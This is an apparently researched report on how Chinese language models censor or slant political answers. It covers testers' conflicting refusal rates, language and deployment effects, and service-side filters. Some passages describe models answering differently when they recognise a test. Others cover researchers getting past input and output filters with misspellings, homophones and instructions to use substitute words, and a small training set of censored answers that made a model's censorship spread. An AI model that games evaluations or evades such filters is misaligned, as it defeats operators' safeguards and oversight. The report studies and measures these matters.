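China Media Project thinks DeepSeek's success drew the government's attention. The company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met China's premier in January 2025 and attended a symposium with Xi Jinping in February. By the end of that month, 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's model for their services. In March the company released an update of V3 that was more evasive than the original. The explanation is plausible, but China Media Project infers government pressure from the timing and does not report any instruction.

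Some of the first drop might also be accidental. Unlike V3, R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. According to SpeechMap, training for reasoning often skews other behaviour if developers don't watch for it. In its tests, xAI's Grok 4.20 fulfilled 98.2% of requests with reasoning and 62.6% without it. But the original R1 and R1-0528 are both reasoning models, so reasoning training does not explain well why complete answers fell from 15 to one between them.

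### How the same models get such different scores

DeepSeek's models from early 2025 refused 36% of questions in Pan and Xu's test and 85% in Promptfoo's. On SpeechMap's questions in Chinese, R1 failed to give a complete answer 70% of the time. The testers may have used different versions, and all three numbers could be correct.

Pan and Xu's average refusal rate depends on their mix of subjects. Their list has 36 questions on sovereignty, mostly about Taiwan and Hong Kong, and 12 on democratic movements. If those numbers were reversed, Baichuan would almost certainly have refused more than 60% of the questions. Removing the 30 less sensitive questions would also have raised the rate, to at most about 46% for DeepSeek and 76% for Baichuan if all their refusals fell on the other 115. A tester who asks only about forbidden subjects should therefore expect a much higher rate than Pan and Xu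 report for the same model.

A single refusal rate over a mixed list also can't show whether a model would pass both of China's refusal tests, because the tests use separate question banks. DeepSeek's 46% refusal rate on Pan and Xu's sensitive questions doesn't mean it would fail, because DeepSeek would have put different questions in its banks.

The type of request matters as much as the subject. "Please tell me about Charter 08" asks for facts, while SpeechMap's requests often ask the model to write criticism. American models also refuse some requests to criticize governments. For *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, of which only DeepSeek is Chinese. It asked for satirical poems and protest flyers about governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries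 that punish criticism of the authorities and 14% of those about freer countries, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. The GPT models in Pan and Xu's study refused between 0 and 2.4% of requests for information. The contrast between Chinese and American models would therefore look smaller in a test built on satire than in one built on factual questions.

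SpeechMap's general scores also show that a censored model can't be identified from its overall refusal rate, though they cover controversial speech on all subjects and aren't evidence about Chinese politics in particular. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, from February 2026, fulfilled about 80% of requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fulfilled 29%. Alibaba's average over its recent models was nonetheless close to that of Anthropic, whose models refuse many requests for reasons unrelated to Beijing. Both averages were near the bottom of the ranking.

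Testers also define refusal differently. Pan and Xu's phrase search would count R1-0528's slogans about Tibet as answers unless they were short and contained an apology, but SpeechMap's judge counted them as evasions. The same replies can therefore make a model look almost completely open under one definition and almost completely closed under another.

AI judges are not very consistent on these borderline cases. When SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with Grok 4.1 Fast as its judge in 2026, it reran the classification of all 569,000 replies. Only about 5% changed category, and the overall share of complete answers barely changed. But about a third of the replies that GPT-4o had called evasive received a different label. Some models' scores also changed considerably, and one small Microsoft model gained more than ten points. The judges' disagreement matters most for a model like R1-0528, whose replies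 in Chinese are nearly all in the evasive category.

Studies disagree on whether the language of the prompt matters, perhaps partly because they define censorship differently. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics and found almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese, whereas SpeechMap found DeepSeek much more open in English. The paper grouped refusals with replies that followed the official line, while SpeechMap's judge assessed whether the reply contained enough information. An English reply that explains a dispute in detail and then takes Beijing's side could therefore count as censored in the paper and complete in SpeechMap. The choice of topics may also have contributed, since even SpeechMap found little difference between languages on territorial claims.

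Finally, a refusal rate depends on the setup as well as the model. After SpeechMap reported that Grok 4 Fast had become more restrictive, xAI changed the model's standing instructions. The share of requests the model fulfilled rose from about 78% to between 94% and 98%, depending on the mode. Chinese models may be just as sensitive to such instructions. ChinaTalk reports that Qwen and Baichuan answered differently on Hugging Face and on their services in China, while DeepSeek and Yi, a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, were more consistent.

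### Different results under one law

CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, counts 611 generative AI services that had registered with the CAC by November 2025. All of them must follow the same Measures, yet the refusal rates of Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study differ by a factor of six. CEIAS gives the study's range as 30% to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM. That omission is defensible because the ChatGLM version in the study came before the Measures, but it reduces the spread to about a factor of two.

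The gap between developers shrinks further if completely inaccurate answers are counted along with refusals. Baichuan, DeepSeek and Ernie Bot then failed to inform the user about 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 32% to 60% for refusals alone. Part of the apparent difference between developers comes from how their models withhold information. *Controlling information in the age of AI* likewise found that DeepSeek refused most often and most plainly, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes misleading.

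The remaining differences between models mean that developers differ in skill or in willingness. Differences in skill would count against the idea that aligning a model with its developer's aims has become routine, because some companies would still be failing to do what a regulator requires. If developers differ in willingness, a permissive model is poor evidence about its developer's skill, because the developer may not have tried very hard. The Measures don't obviously apply to published weights or to services abroad, so a company could reasonably put less effort into controlling those versions.

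DeepSeek's history suggests that, at least in Chinese, political control depended more on the company's willingness than on its ability. According to China Media Project, the company built R1 and R1-0528 from the same V3 model, only four months apart. It may have learned better techniques in that time, but more likely it decided to put more effort into political control. It had less reason to do so in English, because the standard then in force did not require it to test its models in English.

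## What do the models say when they do answer?

Refusal rates don't measure what models say when they do answer. Ozerov found in October 2026 that DeepSeek's latest model refuses many political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse Beijing's positions. A refusal shows users that the subject is off limits, but they will find an official-line answer harder to notice, because a fluent paragraph on Xinjiang in the government's wording looks much like any other answer, especially to someone who has never read about Xinjiang.

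### Guidance as well as censorship

After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, many reports said its model would not discuss Tiananmen or the detention of Uyghurs. By February 2026, according to Axios, there was more evidence that Chinese models were also promoting subtly pro-Beijing views, sometimes in answers about the United States.

The Chinese Communist Party has long distinguished between removing information and steering how people interpret it. It calls the steering "public opinion guidance" (舆论导向). *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI*, published in the China Media Project's newsletter Lingua Sinica, traces the practice to 1989, the year of the Tiananmen killings, and argues that China has adapted it to the regulation and creation of AI. It also describes a related strategy, "public opinion channeling", which dates from 2008, under President Hu Jintao, and relies on the state managing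 the flow of information.

An answer can guide readers without containing a false statement. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech article on tests by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes how Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 answered a question about censorship in the United States. Although the question was not about China, the answer moved from a fairly balanced description of the American situation to a defense of China's approach to governing the internet, on the grounds that it could help preserve social stability and national security.

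The shift from refusing to guiding is less clear-cut than news coverage suggests. In ChinaTalk's early test, DeepSeek already gave answers that favoured the Party, both on its own website and on Hugging Face, and its models have since moved towards refusing. The apparent shift may be partly a change in what journalists looked for, because recognising a slanted answer takes more knowledge of the subject than spotting a refusal.

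### Vals AI's test

Ozerov's study for Vals AI is the broadest of the recent tests. He asked hundreds of free-response questions about facts, opinions and what governments should do, in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish. He also varied what he told the models about where they were running. His main chart shows 25 models: ten Chinese, eleven American, and one each from Canada, France, Germany and South Korea.

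Ozerov counts a response as having a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions and narratives, describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with government authority on a question of principle. The scale runs from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and mixed answers score zero.

This definition measures agreement with Beijing, not inaccuracy. A true statement that reflects well on the Chinese government could count as a lean, and so could a general preference for strong government unrelated to China. That is reasonable for a study of political alignment, but a score of +0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of what a model writes is propaganda.

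The chart appears to list the models from most to least pro-China. If so, the six most pro-China models are all Chinese: DeepSeek R1, Qwen3.8 Max, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. The seventh, Solar Pro 4, is Korean. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro is fourteenth, below three American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and xAI's Grok 4.7 is last. A model's nationality therefore predicts its lean fairly well at the top of the list but not in the middle.

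Individual answers vary too. GLM-5.3 Flash gave a frank answer on human rights, and a provider that offered that answer to the mainland public would be taking a considerable risk under Article 4 of the Measures. Ozerov also found highly critical answers from other Chinese models.

The lean can also appear when nobody asks a political question. Ozerov gave models ordinary tasks that touched on politics only indirectly, and some models inserted official terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's most recent image model did this too, so the behavior isn't limited to models from Chinese developers. Ozerov also tested "decision models", which return quick structured outputs for jobs such as classification, so a company might use one without ever reading prose from it. Some of these models, including one called Jev, assigned high probabilities to some pro-China positions.

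### What a refusal is worth

Ozerov's charts let the reader score a refusal as 0, score it as +1 or leave it out, and this choice can affect a model's average more than its answers do. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, refuses 60, and gives 25 official-line answers (+1) and 15 critical ones (−1). Its average is 0.10 if refusals score 0, 0.70 if they score +1, and 0.25 if they are left out. A second model that never refuses and gives 55 official-line answers and 45 critical ones averages 0.10 under all three rules. The two models therefore tie when refusals score 0 but are 0.60 apart when refusals score +1.

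None of the three rules is correct for every purpose. Scoring a refusal as +1 makes sense for measuring how well a model serves a censor who wants silence, but it gives a misleading score to models that refuse for other reasons. *Model Audit*, a web page that applies an earlier academic test of political favourability to newer models, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts in at least one language, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro at 22.5%. Google probably didn't train Gemini to please Beijing, so Gemini's refusals probably have other causes.

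In that test, a judge compares a model's Chinese and English answers to the same question and picks the one more favourable to Beijing. The judge usually rates a refusal as less favourable than a substantive answer, so a model that refuses only in Chinese would look more critical of Beijing in Chinese. *Model Audit* therefore drops any prompt that the model refused in either language.

Leaving out refusals creates a different problem, because the questions a model answers are probably the less sensitive ones, and this can matter a lot. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions in Aleph Alpha's test, according to Jarvis AI. Every Chinese model in that test gave balanced answers to at least 17% of the questions. If that percentage counts refused questions in the total, V4 Pro gave balanced answers to about half or more of the questions it answered, so its overall result looks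 bad mostly because of its refusals.

### Language

Most of the models Ozerov tested, American as well as Chinese, gave answers more favourable to China when questioned in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models. He also found that answers were slightly but consistently more favourable in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, than in Traditional Chinese, the script used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

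The academic test behind *Model Audit* measured how often a model's Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, so its results don't necessarily contradict the finding about American models. Fortune reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% of the time for GPT-4o. A model whose Chinese answers were always slightly more favourable would score 100% on this test but barely move on Ozerov's scale. The judges were also AI models. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Opus judged the Claude models, according to *Model Audit*, so some models were judging their own answers or those of related models.

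The language of a question can strongly affect a model's answer even when the subject isn't China. *AI Bias* tested GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama on questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs. The language used often made more difference than the choice of model. The survey doesn't test views on Taiwan or Tiananmen, but the result makes it risky to attribute a slant in a model's Chinese-language answers to political training without checking how the same model behaves on other subjects.

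One test points the other way. The China Media Project asked Qwen in three languages whether negative international opinion about China was a national security risk. According to Lingua Sinica, the Chinese and Danish answers were more comprehensive and discussed openly how China manages perceptions. The English answer used stock statements like those of China's foreign ministry. Lingua Sinica calls this preliminary evidence that English speakers may be a priority target for official narratives.

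One question is weak evidence for that, and Ozerov's result rests on hundreds. The frankness in Chinese may also reflect official sources. Public opinion channeling is Chinese state policy, so a model can describe it in Chinese by following those sources, without criticising anyone. The test is still a useful warning that an average across hundreds of questions can hide subjects where the pattern reverses.

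### Stated location and agent harnesses

Ozerov suspected that models use the language of a question as a cue for which perspective to answer from, with English drawing an Anglosphere perspective and Simplified Chinese a mainland one. He tested this by adding an instruction that the model was running inside a company, with either no location given or one in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan. Placing the company in the United States generally reduced the lean.

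This pattern better fits a developer that wants to comply with Chinese law than one that wants to spread propaganda abroad. The Measures cover services for the mainland public, so a model could satisfy the regulator by following the official line for a company in Shanghai and following it less closely for one in Chicago. Such a model would be a poor tool for persuading Americans. The developer may not have planned the difference, though. The models may only be imitating mainland writing, and the language effect in American models suggests that something like this happens without political instruction.

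The lean also depends on the software around the model. Ozerov ran the Chinese models as coding agents in two agent harnesses (software that lets a model work through a task in steps), Pi and one from DeepSeek. The overall lean typically fell, as did refusals and official-line answers. This may be because a coding harness makes the conversation look like programming work, while developers probably did most of their political training on ordinary chats.

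If that is right, the political training depends on the setting as well as the subject. That would be evidence against the idea that Chinese developers have given their models a general motive to protect the Party's reputation, because such a motive should persist when the model runs in different software. DeepSeek's own harness provides the stronger evidence, since the company could easily have tested its models in it.

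Ozerov also found that forcing yes-or-no answers made models much more likely to reason about what answer the tester expected. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it makes tests harder to interpret because a model that recognises a test may answer differently than it would to an ordinary user. This affects Chinese inspectors as much as Western researchers, although inspectors may care less about why an answer is acceptable.

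### Tests by companies with something to sell

Vals AI sells benchmarking, and several other testers have a more direct interest in finding that Chinese models are biased. Aleph Alpha sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies and tries to set itself apart from Chinese competitors, as Jarvis AI notes. Aleph Alpha published its results on 28 September 2026. Its staff chose 967 questions by hand on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship, and its own grading system classified the answers as balanced, party-line, evasive or refused.

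The six Chinese models, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 70%, and Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, for 92%. The gap is large enough that the grader's preferences probably don't explain all of it, and Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers for others to check. But Claude didn't give balanced answers to 30% of the questions, so the test evidently measures something besides agreement with the Chinese government.

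The Chinese models gave mostly balanced answers to general questions that didn't directly concern China. CEIAS looked for spillover by asking Chinese models about many other countries. According to Jarvis AI, phrases from official Chinese rhetoric, such as non-interference in internal affairs and a "community with a shared future for mankind", appeared in answers about human rights, political opposition or surveillance.

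Aleph Alpha also found the party line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Aleph Alpha attributes this to the roughly 3,500 records, out of 9.3 million in the model's later training, that came from DeepSeek and Qwen models. Those records are less than 0.04% of the total, so this explanation is plausible only if they were closely related to the test questions. Jarvis AI treats the explanation as an interpretation.

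On 2 October 2026, CBS News reported a study by Hirundo, an Israeli start-up, of censorship and China-friendly narratives in Qwen. The study found that Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests and rejected references to Winnie the Pooh, the cartoon bear that Chinese internet users have compared to Xi Jinping. Hirundo was about to release its own "Westernized" version of Qwen.

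Hirundo and another company, Interpretic AI, published further measurements later that month. Both were releasing modified Qwen models at the time. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a news article comparing the two, found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team as of 1 November. Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8-27B, in Chinese, the 113 questions from Pan and Xu's list that it counted as politically sensitive. Another language model judged 98 of the answers censored. Interpretic AI did not name the judging model or mention any human checks.

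Nous Research's much lower figure for the same model, 22%, comes from very different questions. According to *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, Nous used 803 prompts in seven categories: free speech, ideology, free markets, education, data protection, democracy and the environment. A model has much less occasion to follow the party line when asked about the environment than when asked about Charter 08.

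The news-rating company NewsGuard tested Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models either repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*.

The models were most likely to repeat false claims about Taiwan's democracy and domestic affairs, in both English and Mandarin. One was that Taiwan was withholding voting notices to suppress opposition turnout in a 2025 recall election. They more often debunked viral hoaxes, such as a video said to show Americans panic-buying televisions. This contrast is more informative than the 60% figure, because a model that was just bad at checking facts should do about equally badly on both subjects. But the test used only ten claims, and it shows how models respond to propaganda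 that the user brings up, which may differ from what they volunteer. The developers did not reply to NewsGuard's requests for comment.

| Tester | Models | Questions | Answers it faulted | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha | Six Chinese models | 967 on sensitive Chinese subjects | 59–83% not balanced | Its own AI for governments and companies |
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | 113 on sensitive Chinese subjects, in Chinese | 87% censored | A modified Qwen3.8-27B |
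| NewsGuard | Five Chinese chatbots | Ten false claims | 60% repeated or not corrected | Reliability ratings of news sites |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 500 of its own | 47% censored, slanted or propaganda | Evaluation and repair of open-weight models |
| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | 803 on seven kinds of values | 22% propaganda | A retrained Qwen3.8-27B |

The firms agree about the direction of these results, and their commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong. But it gives them reasons to choose questions on which Chinese models do badly and to describe the failures broadly. The percentages are therefore best read as measures of five different things, and averaging them would be a mistake.

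### Does the lean deepen with each generation?

LatticeFlow AI, a Swiss company that sells AI risk assessments, claimed in September 2026 that political bias has intensified as Chinese models have become more capable. Its chief executive, Petar Tsankov, said the bias "only gets stronger" as the models get more capable and more widely used.

LatticeFlow tried to avoid judge bias by measuring models' political positions without judges. Its software puts the same questions to Chinese and Western models, breaks their answers into claims and measures where the models agree and disagree. It derives the political axis from those disagreements, so nobody has to define a neutral answer beforehand. GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.7 Max, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were all at the Chinese end of this axis in every category, often because they reframed a subject rather than refusing to discuss it.

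The method removes one source of bias but introduces another. If the axis is built from the ways Chinese and Western models differ, we should expect Chinese models to fall at one end of it. The midpoint also depends on which models LatticeFlow included, and there is no particular reason to treat it as the truth. A position halfway between denying that soldiers killed protesters in 1989 and accurately describing the killings is not neutral. The method is better suited to comparing one Chinese model with another, which is what the claim about generations requires.

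LatticeFlow's evidence for that claim, though, is a comparison of two models. Qwen 3.7 Max was closer to the Chinese end of the scale than Qwen3 32B in all six categories of Chinese politics. The two differ in size and generation, and either could be responsible. Filters may also have affected Qwen 3.7 Max's answers, since Alibaba has run its Max models as a commercial service. And a larger model may write longer answers, with more official claims to count.

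The DeepSeek releases that the China Media Project compared are better evidence because they are successive versions of one company's model. The project's study, *China's Global AI Firewall*, concludes that DeepSeek has increasingly aligned its products with the government's demands, but the comparison ended in May 2025.

Ozerov's results don't support a general trend. His chart apparently puts DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model, above every 2026 model, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in fifth place. DeepSeek's latest model refuses a lot, and scoring those refusals as 0 would pull its average towards the middle. Its lower position may therefore mean that DeepSeek has replaced some official-line answers with refusals, rather than that it has relaxed its controls.

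Zhipu's models seem to have become more open, though the evidence is thin. Lingua Sinica found that GLM-4.7 consistently failed to answer sensitive questions and often stopped generating as soon as it identified a sensitive element, such as a mention of activists. It recited that Taiwan has been "an inseparable part of China’s territory since ancient times." GLM-5.3 Flash, a later model, readily criticised the government's human rights record. But Lingua Sinica asked only a few questions, apparently through Zhipu's own Z.ai service, so the service's filters could explain some of the difference.

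Alibaba fits LatticeFlow's account best. In ChinaTalk's early test, Qwen's political stance changed between platforms, between languages and sometimes between attempts in the same language. Qwen3.8 Max now apparently ranks second among Ozerov's 25 models. If Alibaba's control has become firmer as its models have improved, that would be some evidence that capable models are easier to shape, which matters for the wider inference about alignment. But Alibaba may simply have started trying harder, and the published comparisons don't show which explanation is right.

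## How much of the control sits in the model, and how much in filters around it?

Anyone who treats political refusals as evidence of alignment has to exclude those produced by service filters, since such filters would work in front of any model. This is hard to do from outside, because a filter and a trained model can give the user the same short apology.

### Five chatbots in March 2025

The most detailed study of the filters is *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, which Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive queries, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed every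 version into each service five times, always in a new chat and with web search available, for a total of 1,200 chats per service. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server to compare what the server sent with what the user saw.

The researchers found blocking at three stages. An input filter checks the query and can reject it before the service searches the web or writes anything. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi could also stop after a web search, before sending any of the answer. An output filter checks the answer while the model is writing it, and can cut it off or replace it with an error message. When the researchers asked who leads China, Qwen generated an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content".

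| Service | Queries blocked at least once (of 240) | Most common stage | Share of blocks at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | Output | 79% |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Output | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Output | 62% |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Input | 74% |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Input | 89% |

When Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input, it did so in all five tests, because the filter checked the same words each time. Output blocking was much less consistent. In 349 cases across the services, a query triggered an output block at least once, but only 29 of these cases (8%) involved a block in all five tests. A model words its answer differently each time, so a forbidden name may appear in one answer and not in the next. Output blocks were more consistent when an answer could hardly avoid the trigger, as when DeepSeek had to name China's leader.

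DeepSeek and Qwen had usually written nearly a whole answer before the output filter stopped it, so in those cases the block came from the company's software rather than the model.

Ablove and colleagues then tried to get past the filters. Every query blocked at the input contained a word or combination of words that set off the filter by itself. They got past the input filter by misspelling those words in English or replacing them with similar-sounding ones in Chinese. To get past the output filters, they told the model to use substitutes for sensitive terms or to misspell its whole answer. They eventually got relevant answers to every blocked query, 41 blocked at the input and 197 at the output.

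This may be the study's most useful result on alignment. A model firmly trained to avoid 1989 should often have avoided it despite the misspelling. But a relevant answer may still repeat the official line, and an odd spelling can also get past a trained refusal.

The models themselves rarely refused. The researchers counted 57 refusals written by the models in 6,000 chats, 36 of them from DeepSeek, while filters on Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek alone produced more than 1,100 blocks. This comparison somewhat understates the models' tendency to refuse, because input filters removed some of the most sensitive questions before they reached a model. On questions that did produce a refusal, the model refused in three out of five tests on average. Answers that followed the official line could be just as inconsistent. When asked why the former foreign minister Qin Gang was dismissed, Qwen described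 "a normal cadre rotation exchange" in one test, but reported the dismissal and the alleged affair behind it in the other four.

Ablove and colleagues conclude that training alone can't meet China's strictly enforced legal requirements, because trained models answer inconsistently and users can trick them. That is right if the requirement is the Interim Measures' outright ban on forbidden content, but less clear for the official tests, which tolerate some failures and apply their 90% mark before any filtering. Even if training worked better, companies would have reason to use filters, because they can add a word to a list within minutes of a new scandal, while retraining a model takes much longer.

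The researchers also ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 and found the same patterns of blocking. The companies were therefore applying their filters to users abroad, whom the Measures don't cover, possibly because one set of filters for everyone is easier to run.

### DeepSeek-R1 through its API

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested R1 in February and March 2025 through DeepSeek's API, without the chatbot's web page and search. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives articles censored in China. They also asked about 20 topics unconnected with China, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal. R1 displays its reasoning before its answer, so they could check whether the answer left out anything in the reasoning.

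Qiu and colleagues distinguish two types of suppression. In a "hard refusal", the user gets neither reasoning nor an answer. This happened on 12 topics (1.9%). The API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and an empty reply for the other eight. In "semantic divergence", the reasoning discusses the topic but the answer doesn't. To detect this, they divided the number of topic words in the answer by the number in the reasoning. This ratio was zero on 72 topics (11%). Neither type occurred on the 20 comparison topics.

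The error message must come from a filter. The empty replies and the 72 missing topics could come from either a filter or the model's training. If R1 wrote those answers itself, they are strong evidence of training, because the model had the relevant content and left it out, but they are no evidence of training if DeepSeek's software replaced them. The affected questions mostly concerned criticism of the government or calls for collective action, which either a filter or a trained model might target.

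The 11% may also include some ordinary answers, because many topics are only a word or two long and an answer can discuss one without repeating its name. The 20 comparison topics are too few to rule this out. If ordinary answers scored zero 11% of the time, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no zeros among 20.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to estimate what R1 would have written without suppression by giving R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treating V3's reply as the expected answer. R1's real answers more often left out words such as "transparency", "government" and "data". But the words most often missing also included "comment", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve". V3 received the reasoning as a bare prompt, so it may have reviewed the text as if it were a user's draft, which would make many of the missing words a by-product of the method.

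### R1 outside DeepSeek's service

The main evidence that R1's controls are in the model comes from *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the censorship persists when people run R1 privately from its open weights. The paper separates "global censorship", meaning refusals that most companies' models share, such as refusing to explain hacking, from "local censorship", meaning refusals specific to one developer. The distinction matters when choosing test prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese political subjects, because many were harmful requests with a Chinese theme.

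To build a better set, they gathered questions from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write others. They removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful. They then put the rest to R1 and kept only those it censored, which left 10,030 questions in English. R1 gave a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases, usually about a subject such as Taiwan, and refused outright in 2.7%.

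The researchers then put the same 10,030 questions to V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, outside DeepSeek's own service. V3 gave the stock type of answer to 1,296 (12.92%) and refused 48 (0.48%), so it censored about 13%, compared with 100% for R1.

The test includes only questions that R1 censored, which inflates this gap. R1's 100% is a result of that selection, and the set leaves out any question that V3 censors and R1 answers. If two models each censored half of all questions at random, and a tester kept only the questions that the first model censored, the first would score 100% and the second about 50%, although the two are equally strict.

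R1 nevertheless censored heavily in another test, which kept the questions it answered. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories, and R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. Naseh and colleagues don't report V3's results on these questions. SpeechMap's questions in Chinese weren't selected based on R1's answers either. On those, the gap between R1 and V3 was much smaller, with R1 failing to fully answer 70% of the questions and V3 48%.

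R1's behaviour on other tasks also suggests that the control comes from training. When Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, they saw no censorship. A keyword filter would have stopped many of those requests, since it reacts to forbidden words wherever they appear. R1 reacted to direct questions, which is more like a habit learned from example questions and answers.

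Other models gave very different results on the 10,030 questions. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, a process called distillation, censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. People who run "R1" on an ordinary computer are probably using one of these, because the full model is far too large, so their experience is weak evidence about R1 itself. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, also run locally, gave clear refusals to only 13 questions. The researchers found its official website much stricter, though they don't give a rate. Nearly all the refusals on that website must therefore have come from the service rather than the model.

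Alibaba could probably have trained the refusals into QwQ with little effort. Naseh and colleagues trained a smaller Alibaba model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little. It also began to censor answers on other sensitive subjects. A company may rely on filters because it prefers them, so a model without trained refusals is weak evidence that its developer lacks the skill to train them.

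### Filters in 2026

All these results describe systems from early 2025, but more recent tests show that the companies still filter heavily. In the clearest comparison, from *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked models about the annual reports of international companies. Moonshot's API rejected 20 of his questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but Kimi answered all 20 when he sent the identical requests to the same Moonshot system through another company's proxy.

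Six of the rejected questions were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Eight were about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi. Three DeepSeek models also failed on five Moutai questions each, with the same "Content Exists Risk" error that Qiu and colleagues had seen a year earlier. Zhipu's filter rejected a question about Ralph Lauren, apparently because the company's report mentions protests in Hong Kong. These questions asked for figures such as revenue growth, so there was no political reason for a model to refuse them.

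Other researchers ran into filters while studying something else:

- Zhipu's service rejected every request to GLM-5.3 that contained 1,024 Wikipedia abstracts, according to *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026). Moonshot's service rejected most such requests to Kimi K3, but its filter was erratic. It blocked one prompt ten times in a row after letting it through twice.
- Alibaba Cloud blocked a Qwen3 model at every step of a search task on articles about Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng, three former Chinese leaders, as *SeekerGym* (2026) reports.
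- Moonshot's service cut off Kimi K2.5 with an "unknown error" when it was working as an agent and had to write about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026).

Using a model through a third party doesn't always avoid the filters. Qwen3 Max answered all of Spörer's questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same model, also used through OpenRouter, returned errors on sensitive prompts about Taiwan. The paper attributes these errors to filtering on the server, though it acknowledges that a test through cloud services can't fully separate the effects of filters from those of training.

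### What remains when the filters are gone

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with information operations, which are organised attempts to influence opinion. Its results for Kimi K3 allow an estimate of how much of a hosted model's behaviour comes from the filter. Kimi K3 complied 64 percentage points less often when the claims were critical of China than when they were harmless. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts outright, which can account for at most 27.5 of the 64 points. The other 36 or so must come mainly from the model, unless Moonshot has a second, less visible filter. The model's share could be higher, because it might also have refused many of the blocked prompts if it had received them.

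DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless prompts but 18% of the China-critical ones. *InfoOps Bench* reports outright blocking only by Moonshot, so most of the difference probably comes from training rather than filters. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical prompts than with the harmless ones.

Tests of downloaded weights give the clearest evidence of how much control is in the model itself. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested nine small open-weight models with 16 pointed questions in Chinese about subjects sensitive for the Communist Party. An AI judge scored each answer, excluding refusals, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, released in February 2026, refused nothing and averaged 5.00. Zhipu's GLM-4 averaged 1.08, lower than Microsoft's Phi-4-mini at 1.83. On matching questions about Western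 events, every model scored about 1.

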